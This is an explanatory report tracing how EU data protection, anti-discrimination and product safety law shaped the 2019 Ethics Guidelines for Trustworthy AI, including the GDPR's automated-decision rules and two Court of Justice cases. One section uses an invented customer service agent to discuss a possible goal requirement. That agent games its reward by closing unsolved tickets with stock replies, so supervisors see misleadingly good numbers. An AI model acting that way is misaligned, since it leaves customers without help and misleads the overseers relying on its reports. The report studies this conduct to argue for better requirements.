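# How data protection, anti-discrimination and product safety law shaped the lists of trustworthy AI requirements

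## What are trustworthy AI lists, and what would a requirement about a system's own goals ask?

Governments, standards bodies and expert committees use the label "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people have good grounds to rely on. Since the late 2010s, many of them have published lists of the qualities a system needs to earn the label. Most of these lists include privacy, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight and robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly despite errors, attacks or unusual conditions. In this report, a "property list" is any official or expert list of this kind.

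The law covered several of these qualities long before they appeared in lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. Data protection law deals with privacy, anti-discrimination law with unequal treatment, and product safety law with dangerous goods. The European Union had all three in place when it turned to AI, so it is a good place to trace how older law shaped the lists. It is also a good place to study a gap in the early lists, which cover in detail how people should build and use AI systems but contain no requirement about what a system itself is trying to achieve.

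### The seven requirements of April 2019

The main European list is the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a committee that the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in June 2018. The expert group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives an account from the inside, having coordinated the group. Its 52 members included ethicists, lawyers, computer scientists and engineers from universities, along with people from companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. They started from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and international human rights law, took four ethical principles from these (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and derived seven requirements from the principles. Put together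 from Smuha's account and the short wording in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the seven are:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: resistance to attack, a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, accuracy, reliability and reproducible results.
3. Privacy and data governance: respect for privacy, data of good quality and integrity, and proper control of access to them.
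4. Transparency: records that make a decision traceable, explanations suited to the person receiving them, and notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: avoidance of unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, and a say for those the system affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: sustainability, and attention to the effects on society, democracy and other living beings.
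7. Accountability: audits, reporting of negative impacts, and redress.

Following the list was optional. Commission expert groups cannot make binding rules, and the Commission had expressly asked this one for voluntary guidance, as Smuha points out in reply to critics who wanted something stronger. One such critic was Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was on the expert group. In *Laying down the law on AI*, it supported the values in the guidelines but insisted that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. In July 2020 the expert group followed up with a self-assessment checklist for developers, which also had no legal force.

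The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, so existing law was still part of the scheme. A company broke no rule merely by ignoring the seven requirements, but the same conduct could easily break a law already in force.

### The three bodies of law

Data protection law protects people when others handle information about them. Its main instrument is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes a complaint with a customer number on it. The law centres on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The law applies whenever anyone collects, stores, consults or otherwise processes personal data by automated means, except in purely household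 activity. It does not cover a system that handles no personal data.

Anti-discrimination law protects people against worse treatment on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. EU directives, which each member state must turn into national law, ban such treatment in different areas of life depending on the ground. The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and occupation, and binds both public bodies and private firms. A separate directive on racial or ethnic origin extends the ban beyond employment to healthcare, social security and the supply of goods and services. Both directives prohibit direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse on a protected ground, and indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular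 disadvantage without sufficient justification. The treatment itself triggers the law, as when an employer turns down an applicant or a shop serves one customer worse than another. According to LawEuro's *Access to supply of goods and services, including housing*, a copy of a handbook on the subject, decisions by national bodies suggest that the rules on services cover the level of service a customer receives, as well as whether the customer is served at all.

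Product safety law protects the health and safety of people who use goods. Some products, such as machinery, have their own EU rules. Consumer products without such rules come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaced a 2001 directive that was in force when the expert group wrote. A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, but importers and distributors also have some. Placing a product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, triggers these duties. Before then, the manufacturer must carry out a risk analysis and draw up technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. Under the 2023 regulation, assessors must also consider a product's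 "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature calls for that.

### Four things that people call a purpose

The words "purpose", "aim", "objective" and "goal" are common in discussions of AI, and at least one of them appears in each of these three bodies of law. They do not always mean the same thing, and an invented example helps to keep the meanings apart.

A broadband company buys an AI customer service agent to help its customers. The agent reads their messages, answers them and can change their account settings. Each complaint opens a ticket, a record that stays open until the agent or a member of staff marks it closed. The supplier trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and the training process makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent received one point for each ticket closed, so it learned to close tickets whether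 or not it had solved the problem.

This can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose the agent can solve 700 of every 1,000 tickets. If it closes those and passes the other 300 to staff for no points, it earns 700 points. If it instead sends those 300 customers a polite stock answer and closes their tickets too, it earns 1,000. Training favours the stock answer because it earns more points.

To identify this agent's purpose, a data protection lawyer would look to the purpose of the controller, which here is the broadband company. The company decides why it processes its customers' names, account details and messages, and its purpose is to deal with their complaints. That purpose is a fact about the company and would be the same if the company replaced the agent with more staff.

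A product lawyer would look for the system's intended purpose. The AI Act, the binding regulation on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (*Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions). The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the notion to EU product safety law. The lawyer would find the intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which in the example describe a tool for resolving customers' support requests.

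An engineer might answer with the specified objective, which is what the developers tell a system to optimise, such as a cost function to minimise or a reward to maximise. Here it is the point the system earns for each closed ticket. People choose this objective, as they choose the controller's purpose and the intended purpose, but they write it in code, and it is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure. A computer can count closed tickets much more easily than it can record whether a customer's connection works again.

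The remaining kind of goal is the learned goal, which is what the trained system actually pursues, as inferred from its behaviour. For the ticket agent, this is getting tickets closed, whether or not the problem is solved. Calling this outcome the agent's goal means that it predicts the agent's behaviour better than another outcome does across changing circumstances. It implies nothing about awareness or desire. For example, if the agent could repair a fault in twenty minutes but, over many trials, keeps pressing a button that closes the ticket at once, then "close the ticket" describes its goal better than "help the customer".

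| Sense | Who settles it | Where to look for it | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's purpose | The broadband company | The company's privacy notice and records | Dealing with customers' complaints |
| Intended purpose | The supplier | Instructions, sales material, technical documentation | Resolving support requests |
| Specified objective | The supplier's developers | The training code | One point for each closed ticket |
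| Learned goal | Nobody directly; it comes out of training | The agent's behaviour | Getting tickets closed, solved or not |

In this example the learned goal matches the specified objective. The problem is that the reward poorly represented what the company and the supplier wanted, which a careful reader of the training code could have noticed. But a learned goal can also differ from the specified objective. If nearly every ticket in the training data closed just after the customer wrote "thank you", an agent might learn to obtain thanks. In use, it might then keep chatting pleasantly with satisfied customers while their tickets stayed open, and nobody could have predicted that from the reward. So a system can go wrong because people specify something other than what they intend, or because it learns something other than what they specify. Inspecting the code helps to find the first problem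 but may miss the second entirely.

### What a goal requirement would demand

A goal requirement concerns what an AI system itself is pursuing, rather than what people use it for or what results it produces. One version would require the supplier to provide evidence that the learned goal matches what the people responsible for the system intend. For the ticket agent, the supplier would first state the intended goal in a testable form, such as that the fault is gone or a member of staff has taken over the case. It would then disclose the reward, look for situations in which the reward and the intended goal would favour different behaviour, and test what the trained agent does in them. Since further training can change what a system pursues, the supplier would have to repeat these steps after any substantial update.

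An agent could fail such a requirement before it had let down a single customer. Suppose it aims to close tickets quickly rather than to help customers, but all the tickets in its first month are easy, and solving the problem is the quickest way to close each one. Its results would be faultless, and identical to those of an agent that aims to help customers, until a hard ticket arrived.

A goal requirement would add something to testing results in more situations, even if the evidence for a learned goal consists of behaviour. The idea of a goal determines which situations are worth testing (those where closing and solving require different actions), and it supports a prediction about situations that nobody has tested. An ordinary test of results gives much less basis for such a prediction. But a learned goal can only be inferred from evidence, and a given stretch of behaviour usually fits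 more than one goal. A workable goal requirement would therefore need a standard of proof, which a regulator might find hard to set.

A system could also meet the goal requirement without being good, so a list would need other requirements too. If the broadband company wanted to wear its customers down until they gave up complaining, an agent that faithfully pursued that aim would pass.

A requirement about a system's own goals overlaps with some of the other requirements, though less than one might expect. Accuracy, in the guidelines, is about correct judgements and predictions. The ticket agent may diagnose every fault correctly and still close the ticket of a customer whose line is dead. Better judgement might even make matters worse, if it helped the agent pick out the customers least likely to complain again. The AI Act's definition of performance, in the European Commission's edition,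 is closer to a requirement about goals. It reads "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and a supplier who measured performance by counting solved tickets would notice the 300 that weren't solved. But a system can have an ability and not use it, as when the agent closes a ticket it could have solved.

Security concerns attackers, and nobody has attacked the ticket agent. It is doing what its training made it do.

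Human oversight is closer to a requirement about a system's own goals. The European Commission's summary mentions three forms of it. Roughly, human-in-the-loop means a person can step in at each decision, human-on-the-loop means a person monitors the system as it runs, and human-in-command means a person keeps control over whether and how to use it. All three let someone correct the agent, provided that person can tell that something is wrong. If an agent aims to close tickets rather than solve the problems they describe, a supervisor who sees only the number of closed tickets will think it is doing well. Conversely, an agent with exactly the intended goal but no supervisor would satisfy a goal requirement and fail the one on oversight.

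Auditability, which falls under accountability, is perhaps the closest the list comes to a requirement about a system's own goals. It allows for the assessment of "algorithms, data and design processes", so an auditor who examined the agent's design would find the reward for closed tickets and could guess the agent's goal from it. But auditability only gives the auditor access and sets no standard that the goal has to meet. Under the seven requirements, the auditor could judge the reward only by its effects on customers.

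The expert group had well-developed legal categories for a controller's purpose, the treatment of protected groups and the risks of a product in foreseeable use, but none of these covers a goal that belongs to the system. That may explain why the early lists had no goal requirement, or it may be a coincidence. The group could instead have left goals out because its members doubted that the systems of 2019 had any goals worth regulating, or because nobody knew how to test for them.

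## How did the expert group get from existing rights to seven requirements?

The expert group went from rights to principles to requirements twice, first for a public draft in December 2018 and then for the final guidelines in April 2019. The rights stayed much the same, but the principles and requirements changed. Comparing the two versions helps show what the group took from law and what it took from elsewhere.

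### How the group worked

The Commission wanted a draft by the end of 2018 and a revised version three months later. According to Smuha, the group first met on 28 June 2018 and held nine meetings, five of them before the draft came out on 18 December. A six-week public consultation followed and drew more than 500 comments. The group also heard from representatives of the member states in January 2019. Its last meeting before adopting the text was on 18 and 19 March. It had to work on a second report, on policy and investment, during the same months. Some members complained about the schedule, which favoured the use of existing material.

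Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, used official biographies to classify the expert group's 52 members by affiliation, counting anyone with two affiliations in both categories. Industry accounted for 42%, universities for 26%, and other research bodies and civil society organisations for 16% each; no member represented a government.

The rules of procedure required the group to adopt its documents by consensus and to vote only if consensus failed, so no bloc could impose its views on the others. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, although the first page states that not every member agrees with every sentence.

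Smuha describes the decision to build on fundamental rights as an important step towards agreement. The members did not even share a vocabulary at first, since "bias" means different things to computer scientists and ethicists. She explains that human rights are often proposed as one of the best candidates for a morality everyone can accept, and that a framework based on them was also more likely to be accepted outside Europe. This is a participant's explanation, but it fits the group's composition and its consensus rule.

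The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives a more practical reason. The EU had applied fundamental rights for decades, the group wrote, so relying on them would reduce regulatory uncertainty for users, investors and innovators. The final guidelines repeat the point about decades of practice. The group thus chose rights because its members could agree on them and because Europe had experience in applying them. Neither reason establishes that rights cover every way an AI system might go wrong.

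### From rights to principles

The Charter arranges the EU's fundamental rights under six titles: dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. The group's draft sorted the rights most relevant to AI into five families: human dignity; the freedom of the individual; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. It then explained what each family meant for AI. Freedom, for example, required protection from surveillance, deception and manipulation. Dignity required respect for people as individuals "rather than merely as data subjects". "Data subject" is the GDPR's term for the person whom the data concern, so the group was using the vocabulary of data protection law from the first step.

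The High-Level Expert Group on AI used one example to show how a right leads to a principle. The right to human dignity recognises that every person has inherent worth. The group derived from it the principle of autonomy, which holds that people should be free to make choices about their own lives. People need information to make such choices, so the principle leads to informed consent. The group called informed consent a "value", meaning a more concrete guide to upholding the principle.

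None of these steps is a strict deduction. A person could accept that everyone has inherent worth and still conclude that the state should protect people from their own bad choices. The group conceded that the relationship only appears to be linear and that values may often come before rights or principles. Informed consent, where the example ends, is not one of the requirements in either version. So the group had a great deal to decide for itself. The Charter also protects the rights to marry, to strike and to seek asylum, and none of these became a requirement for AI.

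The group's draft had five principles: beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and hold someone responsible for it. In the final version, the group dropped beneficence, kept explicability and renamed the other three. Non-maleficence became prevention of harm, justice became fairness, and autonomy became respect for human autonomy.

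Smuha reports that beneficence was among the most controversial subjects in the group, along with the draft's passage on long-term concerns about AI. Members of the same stakeholder group often disagreed. Smuha does not explain why the principle was dropped. One possible reason is that it fits badly with rights. A person harmed by an AI system may have a legal claim, but nobody can sue a company for failing to build an AI system that would have done good.

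### Ten requirements become seven

The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, to stress that all were equally important. They were accountability, data governance, design for all, governance of AI autonomy (meaning human oversight), non-discrimination, respect for human autonomy, respect for privacy, robustness, safety and transparency.

The group merged eight of its original ten requirements into four. It combined privacy with data governance, and robustness with safety. It combined non-discrimination with design for all, the requirement that people can use a system whatever their age, disability or social status, and added "diversity" and "fairness" to the title. Governance of AI autonomy and respect for human autonomy became human agency and oversight. The group kept the names of the other two, accountability and transparency, and added only one new heading, societal and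 environmental well-being.

Much of the requirement on societal and environmental well-being was already in the draft, where the group had discussed it as part of the principles. Under beneficence, the group had called for AI that supports sustainability, democracy and a fair society. Under non-maleficence, it had raised the environmental impact of AI, including the computing power that systems use and the mining of minerals for batteries. After the group dropped beneficence as a principle, much of it returned in this requirement. The European Commission's summary of the requirement begins with the words "AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations".

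The final list also made stakeholder participation, traceability and auditability parts of the requirements themselves, whereas in the draft they were methods for meeting the requirements.

The group also added a section on trade-offs, because commenters wanted to know what to do when two requirements conflict. The draft had said little more than that there was no set way to resolve such conflicts. Under the final text, as Smuha recounts, developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form, and they may not balance certain rights, such as human dignity, against anything else. This distinction between absolute rights and rights that a government may limit for good reason is standard in human rights law.

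The merger that produced human agency and oversight changed both the title and the basis for deciding how much testing and governance a system needed. In the draft, the amount depended on how much autonomy people gave the system. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper issued on the same day as the final guidelines, has a nearly identical sentence in which the amount depends on how little oversight a human can exercise. More autonomy often comes with less oversight, but a system can have a lot of both. For example, the broadband company's ticket agent could decide every case by itself while a member of staff reviewed each decision afterwards.

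The draft passage on AI autonomy also required that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". A feedback signal is information a learning system receives about how well it is doing, such as the ticket agent's points. How a system behaves with less of this information is close to the concern behind a goal requirement. The Commission's account of the merged requirement has no equivalent, but that account is a short summary, so the omission is weak evidence of what the group thought.

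### The order of the Charter

For the final version, the group replaced alphabetical order with the order in which the related rights appear in the Charter, without ranking the seven requirements. The guidelines link each requirement to one or more of the four principles, and each principle to articles of the Charter. They mostly do not link requirements directly to articles, so the last column of this table gives the closest matches inferred from the Charter's wording.

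| Requirement | Principle (stated) | Charter articles for that principle (stated) | Closest articles (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | 1 (dignity) and 6 (liberty) | 1 and 6 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | 3 (physical and mental integrity) | 3 |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | 3 | 7 (private life) and 8 (personal data) |
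| Transparency | Explicability | 47 (effective remedy and fair trial) | 8 (access to one's own data) or 11 (freedom to receive information) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | 21 (non-discrimination) and following | 21 and 26 (persons with disabilities) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | 21 and following; 3 | 37 (environmental protection) |
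| Accountability | Fairness | 21 and following | 47 |

The stated links do not produce the order that the group claimed. Transparency is fourth on the list but is linked to Article 47, near the end of the Charter, while accountability is last and is linked to Article 21. The inferred links do produce the claimed order, running through Articles 1, 3, 7, 21, 37 and 47. So the group probably had more direct connections in mind than it wrote down, most clearly between the privacy requirement and Articles 7 and 8. Transparency is the least certain case, because either Article 8 or Article 11 would put it fourth. The choice matters because only Article 8 would tie transparency to data protection.

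The ordering is limited evidence that the requirements came from the Charter. Six of the seven headings cover requirements that were already in the alphabetical list, so the group rearranged most of its list after it had chosen the contents. The Charter also covers so much of public life that one could probably arrange many lists of good conduct this way.

Direct references to legal instruments are better evidence, and the draft has several. In the section on non-discrimination, the High-Level Expert Group on AI cited Directive 2000/78/EC for the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, and also cited Article 21 of the Charter. In the section on privacy, the group required full compliance with the GDPR. It linked design for all to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The sections on robustness and safety do not refer to any law. The group supported its call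 for reproducible results by pointing to AI researchers' growing awareness that reproducibility matters. It mentioned safety legislation elsewhere in the draft, as an example of existing rules that make AI more trustworthy.

### Lawful, ethical and robust

The revision also produced the three-part definition of trustworthy AI. The draft definition had only two components. The first was "ethical purpose", which covered compliance with fundamental rights and applicable regulation as well as respect for "core principles and values". "Purpose" here meant the purpose of the people who develop, deploy and use AI. The second component was technical robustness and reliability.

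Many commenters objected that this first component mixed up law and ethics. The mixture was at least confusing, since a company could not tell which parts it was free to ignore, and it could also encourage "ethics-washing", in which companies or governments offer voluntary ethical commitments to avoid binding rules. Smuha writes that the group set up a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion from the document. The group then divided the first component into lawful AI and ethical AI, and clarified the status of fundamental rights, which the draft had sometimes treated as moral entitlements and sometimes as rights that a court can enforce.

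After this change, the Charter's rights were both part of the law that every developer had to obey and the source of ethical principles that went further than the law. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* describes this explicit basis in human rights as an advantage because it gives the principles more force.

The double role makes it harder to say what the group took from legislation. The GDPR gives effect to the right to data protection, and the group's privacy requirement is based on the same family of rights, so the two could resemble each other even if the group did not draw on the GDPR. The European Commission observed that many provisions of EU law already reflected one or more of the seven requirements, and gave safety, data protection, privacy and environmental rules as examples. This overlap does not show whether the group borrowed from those provisions.

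One way to tell whether the group drew on a statute or on the right behind it is to look for details found only in the statute. An example is the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Article 21 of the Charter simply prohibits discrimination, while the directive contains the two definitions that the group used in its draft. A general statement that AI systems should respect privacy has no such detail, so it could come from the Charter, a statute or ethics.

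### The principles from medical ethics

The group took the draft's five principles from AI4People, a project to set out an ethical framework for AI, rather than directly from the Charter, and acknowledged that the project had already proposed and justified them. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published the project's findings as *AI4People* on 26 November, about three weeks before the draft. They had collected 47 principles from six earlier documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI and a UK House of Lords committee report. They then compared these with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

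The four principles came from medicine. The expert group credited them to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In a hospital, autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment, and justice often concerns who gets scarce or experimental treatments. Floridi and colleagues found that the four also fitted AI surprisingly well, but did not cover the need to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. All six documents referred to this need in some way, so the project added explicability as a fifth principle.

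The principles therefore seem less directly derived from rights than the draft suggests. The group had a ready-made set of principles and explained how they fitted with fundamental rights. Even its precedent for deriving principles from rights was a medical one, the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine.

The medical route may also explain why the final guidelines link privacy to the prevention of harm, although the Charter has separate articles for it. All six documents that Floridi and colleagues compared covered privacy, five as a principle of its own and one as part of human rights, and the project classed it under non-maleficence. Privacy could therefore have reached the list through ethics alone. But the six documents came from countries with privacy laws, so those laws could still have influenced the list indirectly.

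Floridi and colleagues also noticed that the six documents warned against harm without making clear whether the people who develop AI or the technology itself should avoid causing it. They decided that they did not need to choose, because the point was to prevent harm, whether it came from human intent or from the unpredicted behaviour of machines. A principle that covers harm from any source does not lead naturally to a separate requirement about what goals a system pursues. So medical ethics, as well as law, could partly explain why the list has no such requirement.

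A second ethical source was closer to the law because it was itself partly legal in origin. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, adopted its own principles for AI in March 2018. Its representative presented them at the expert group's first meeting, and Smuha calls them the expert group's first theoretical input. The European Group's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) bases the principles on values in the EU Treaties and the Charter.

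In the statement, the ethics group also argued for human oversight. It held that only human beings have autonomy in the moral sense, the capacity to set one's own rules and goals, so calling a machine autonomous is something of a misnomer. It argued that human dignity requires that people can intervene in matters that concern them, and that the choice of final goals "cannot be left to machines". The group also endorsed "meaningful human control", a principle that campaigners first suggested for future weapons. Human oversight therefore comes partly from a debate about weapons, outside data protection, anti-discrimination and product safety law. The objection to calling machines autonomous may also be why the heading "governance of AI autonomy" disappeared, though Smuha does not mention it.

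The expert group therefore copied at most part of its list from law. Copying would explain the draft's definitions of discrimination and the duty to comply with the GDPR, but not explicability or the four medical principles. Law may still have influenced which ethical principles the group kept. It dropped only beneficence, which has no obvious counterpart among enforceable rights. The evidence for this influence is weak, because the group kept explicability, which is only loosely connected to Article 47, and much of beneficence returned under societal and environmental well-being.

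## Which requirements came from data protection law?

Privacy, transparency, accountability and part of human oversight have counterparts in data protection law, but the expert group followed that law more closely for some than for others. It repeated an article of the GDPR almost word for word for human oversight, while its draft on accountability had little in common with the law except the name.

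### From paper files to the GDPR

The main ideas of data protection law date from the 1970s, when governments and companies were moving their files onto computers. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices with five rules. No organisation should keep a secret system of records about people. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it. They should be able to correct mistakes, and to stop the organisation from using the information for a new purpose without their consent. The organisation should make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

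The OECD, an organisation of industrialised democracies, adopted its own privacy guidelines in 1980. They set out eight principles: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. The accountability principle makes the data controller answerable for complying with the other seven.

The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970, and Sweden, France and Germany soon had national laws, as Papakonstantinou and De Hert recount in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022). When the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, Italy and Greece were the only member states without such a law. The Directive combined the national approaches, and the GDPR later replaced it.

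Article 5 of the GDPR contains the current version of the data protection principles. Controllers must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and collect them for stated purposes. They may keep only the data they need, and only for as long as they need them. They must also keep the data accurate and secure, and be able to show that they comply with all these principles.

Other articles turn the principles into specific duties. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people when it makes certain automated decisions about them and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires controllers to build the principles into their processing from the planning stage. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose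 a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

### Privacy, transparency and accountability

The draft required full compliance with the GDPR, which was almost certainly the main legal source of the privacy requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also extended privacy to information that a system generates about a user, such as records of how the user responded to recommendations. This matches the GDPR's broad definition of personal data.

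Data governance shares a heading with privacy in the final list but has a different background. In the draft it mainly concerned the quality of training data. For example, the group warned against putting pictures of the same person in both the training set and the test set, because that would invalidate the test. Keeping the two sets separate in this way is standard practice in machine learning. The GDPR's accuracy principle requires data about a person to be correct. A data set can meet that requirement and still produce a poor system if it covers too few kinds of people.

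Transparency overlaps with Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR when someone wants to know how a system reached a decision about them. But the expert group also wanted developers to be open about their data sources and development processes for any model that uses human data, affects people or has some other morally significant impact. This includes models that affect people without processing personal data, which the GDPR does not cover.

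The group was also interested in explanation for technical reasons, which apply even when no personal data is involved. It pointed out that a small change in the input can lead a neural network to confuse a school bus with an ostrich, and that developers need to understand such errors to build reliable systems. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine also goes beyond the GDPR, which requires notice of certain automated decisions but has no general rule about chatbots. The group justified this duty by the risk of manipulation.

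The GDPR and the draft guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI use the word "accountability" for different things. In the GDPR it means being able to show compliance, much as in the OECD's 1980 principle. In the draft guidelines it meant making amends, through mechanisms that ranged from compensation to fault-finding and reconciliation. The group wrote that money may put things right when a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, but that a victim of discrimination may care at least as much about an explanation and an apology. The GDPR also has rules on compensation, but they are separate from its accountability principle. The audits and reports that the group added in the final version are closer to that principle, although auditing is common in many fields and need not have come from the GDPR.

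Data protection law also influenced the methods the group recommended. The draft's section on building law and ethics into the design of a system gave two existing examples, privacy by design and security by design. The final guidelines recommended assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights before development begins. This assessment resembles the one under Article 35, but it covers all fundamental rights and does not depend on the use of personal data.

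### The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

The clearest case of a requirement inherited from data protection law began with the French law of January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involved assessing human conduct. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that profiled the person's character, and an administrative body or private company could not use that processing as its only basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning in automated processing when someone used the results against them.

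The 1995 Directive extended a version of this right across the EU. Article 15 covered solely automated decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work, if they had legal or other significant effects. Article 12 gave people access to the logic involved. The Directive dropped the special ban on automated profiles in court decisions. The GDPR kept the basic structure and strengthened the safeguards, most importantly by adding an express right to human intervention.

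| Text | Decisions covered | What the affected person has |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, Articles 2 and 3 | Assessments of human conduct based on an automated profile | Protection from such decisions; a right to know and challenge the data and reasoning |
| 1995 Directive, Articles 12 and 15 | Solely automated evaluations of personal aspects, with legal or significant effects | Protection with exceptions; access to the logic; safeguards such as a chance to state a view |
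| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions, including profiling, with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection with exceptions; access to the logic; human intervention; a right to state a view and contest the decision |
| Ethics Guidelines of 2019, human agency | The same decisions, where they affect "users" | A voluntary commitment from those who develop and deploy the system |

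In the final guidelines, the expert group described this right as key to human agency. It repeated the GDPR's conditions that the decision be solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, and cited Article 22 in a footnote. The Charter contains no such conditions, so in this case the group clearly drew on the GDPR as well as the right behind it.

The draft mentioned a right to "human-centric appeal, review and/or scrutiny" of decisions by AI systems, but did not include the conditions of Article 22. The revision brought this part of the list closer to the GDPR, even though the group was separating ethics from law in the same months.

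Specialists also noticed the connection later. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidelines for researchers, describes the requirement of human agency and oversight as "clearly linked" to the GDPR's rights on automated decisions. Barry O'Sullivan, who was vice-chair of the expert group, presented a table by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, that matches the requirement with GDPR Articles 13, 14, 22 and 35. These later comparisons are weaker evidence of the requirement's origin than the group's own footnote.

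Article 22 accounts for only part of the requirement. It lets people ask for human intervention in decisions about themselves, whereas the guidelines also call for people to monitor and control a system whether or not anyone complains.

The group also wrote "users" where the GDPR protects the data subject. The change matters because a person who applies for a loan may never use, or even hear of, the system that scores them.

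### What the Court of Justice made of it

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the first case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit information agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics.

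A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

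Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that the agency makes a decision under Article 22 when it calculates a score that plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

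The CJEU was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank would have to but generally could not, because it lacked the information. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In each case the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

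Under the judgment, human oversight at the end of the process does not always take a score outside Article 22. The score stays within it if a bank employee follows the score almost every time. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority compared AI systems with credit agencies because organisations often use such systems to prepare decisions.

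The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what a controller has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that this was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

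An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged this too. An expert appointed by the next court thought the company should disclose, among other things, the data it had used, the mathematical formula and the value it gave her for each factor.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for four years instead of one. A complex formula alone, or a detailed description of every step, is not concise and intelligible enough, and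 the company must explain the system even if it is complex. In CK's case, the company also had to explain why the actual profile was so different from the one it had shown her.

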